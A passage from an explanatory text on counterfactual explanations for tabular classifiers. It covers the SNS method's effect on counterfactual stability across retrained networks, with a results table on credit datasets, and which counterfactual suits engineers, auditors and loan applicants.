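Here σ is the network's probability for the desired decision, and t x′ is the case with every feature multiplied by t. The integral is the average probability along a straight line from a case whose features are all zero to x′. If the analyst has standardised the table, the line starts at the average applicant. The average is higher when the probability is already high well before x′ than when it jumps up just before the end. Black and colleagues use this average, estimated from ten points, because optimising the steepness directly would be too slow.

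Black and colleagues tested SNS on six tabular datasets. For each, they trained a network, generated counterfactuals, and trained 100 more networks with different random starting weights. The table shows how often the new networks labeled a counterfactual differently from the original network, before and after SNS. PGD is projected gradient descent. They did not apply SNS to the last two methods.

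| Starting method | German Credit | HELOC | Taiwanese credit default | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L1 change | 56% → 7% | 43% → 0% | 78% → 4% | too few found |
| Smallest L2 change | 56% → 6% | 61% → 0% | 72% → 4% | 77% → 13% |
| PGD | 61% → 12% | 11% → 0% | 24% → 11% | 94% → 16% |
| Guided by prototypes | 40% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
| Generative network | 35% | 15% | 20% | 11% |

Retraining the model from the same starting weights with one training row removed also made many counterfactuals fail. On HELOC, 55% of those with the smallest L2 change failed, and SNS reduced this to zero.

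The L1 search was more stable than the L2 search on HELOC, slightly less stable on Taiwanese credit default and equally stable on German Credit. This isn't a clean test of the norms, because the L2 search often failed to find the smallest L2 change. On German Credit, its changes had an average L2 length of 4.49, compared with 1.33 for the L1 search. Black and colleagues did not test DeepFool, but its output shares the weakness of lying close to the decision boundary.

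SNS achieves stability by moving counterfactuals farther from the original input. On HELOC, it raised the average length of the L2 search's changes from 0.11 to 1.71. But distance alone predicted stability poorly, explaining 17% of the variation in failure rates on HELOC and at most 6% on the other datasets. SNS also has no term for sparsity, so it may change features that the starting method left unchanged.

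### Which output suits which purpose

An engineer measuring a classifier's margin needs the nearest point on the decision boundary under a stated norm, with every feature free to change. In the four-feature loan example, changing income alone would overstate the L2 distance and make the classifier look more robust than it is. Plausibility matters only if the engineer wants to know how the classifier treats realistic cases. The engineer has to measure the margin again after retraining.

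An auditor can use DeepFool's full list to see which features most affect the score near a case, provided that the columns are on comparable scales. To check whether the classifier uses race directly, the auditor should change race alone, even if the result is an unusual person. A more plausible counterfactual could mislead the auditor. If a lender ignores savings, a realistic applicant with a higher income will still have higher savings, so the explanation will list savings even though they had no effect on the decision. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci warn that people may confuse what affects a classifier's output with what affects outcomes in the world.

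Advice for a person's next application has to meet more conditions than an explanation of a past refusal. It should name a few actions that the person finds acceptable, account for how those actions affect other features, and lead to a realistic case well past the decision boundary. The bank could also train several versions of its classifier and give only advice that would lead to approval under nearly all of them. DeepFool does none of this by itself, and restricting it to fewer features only shortens the list of changes.
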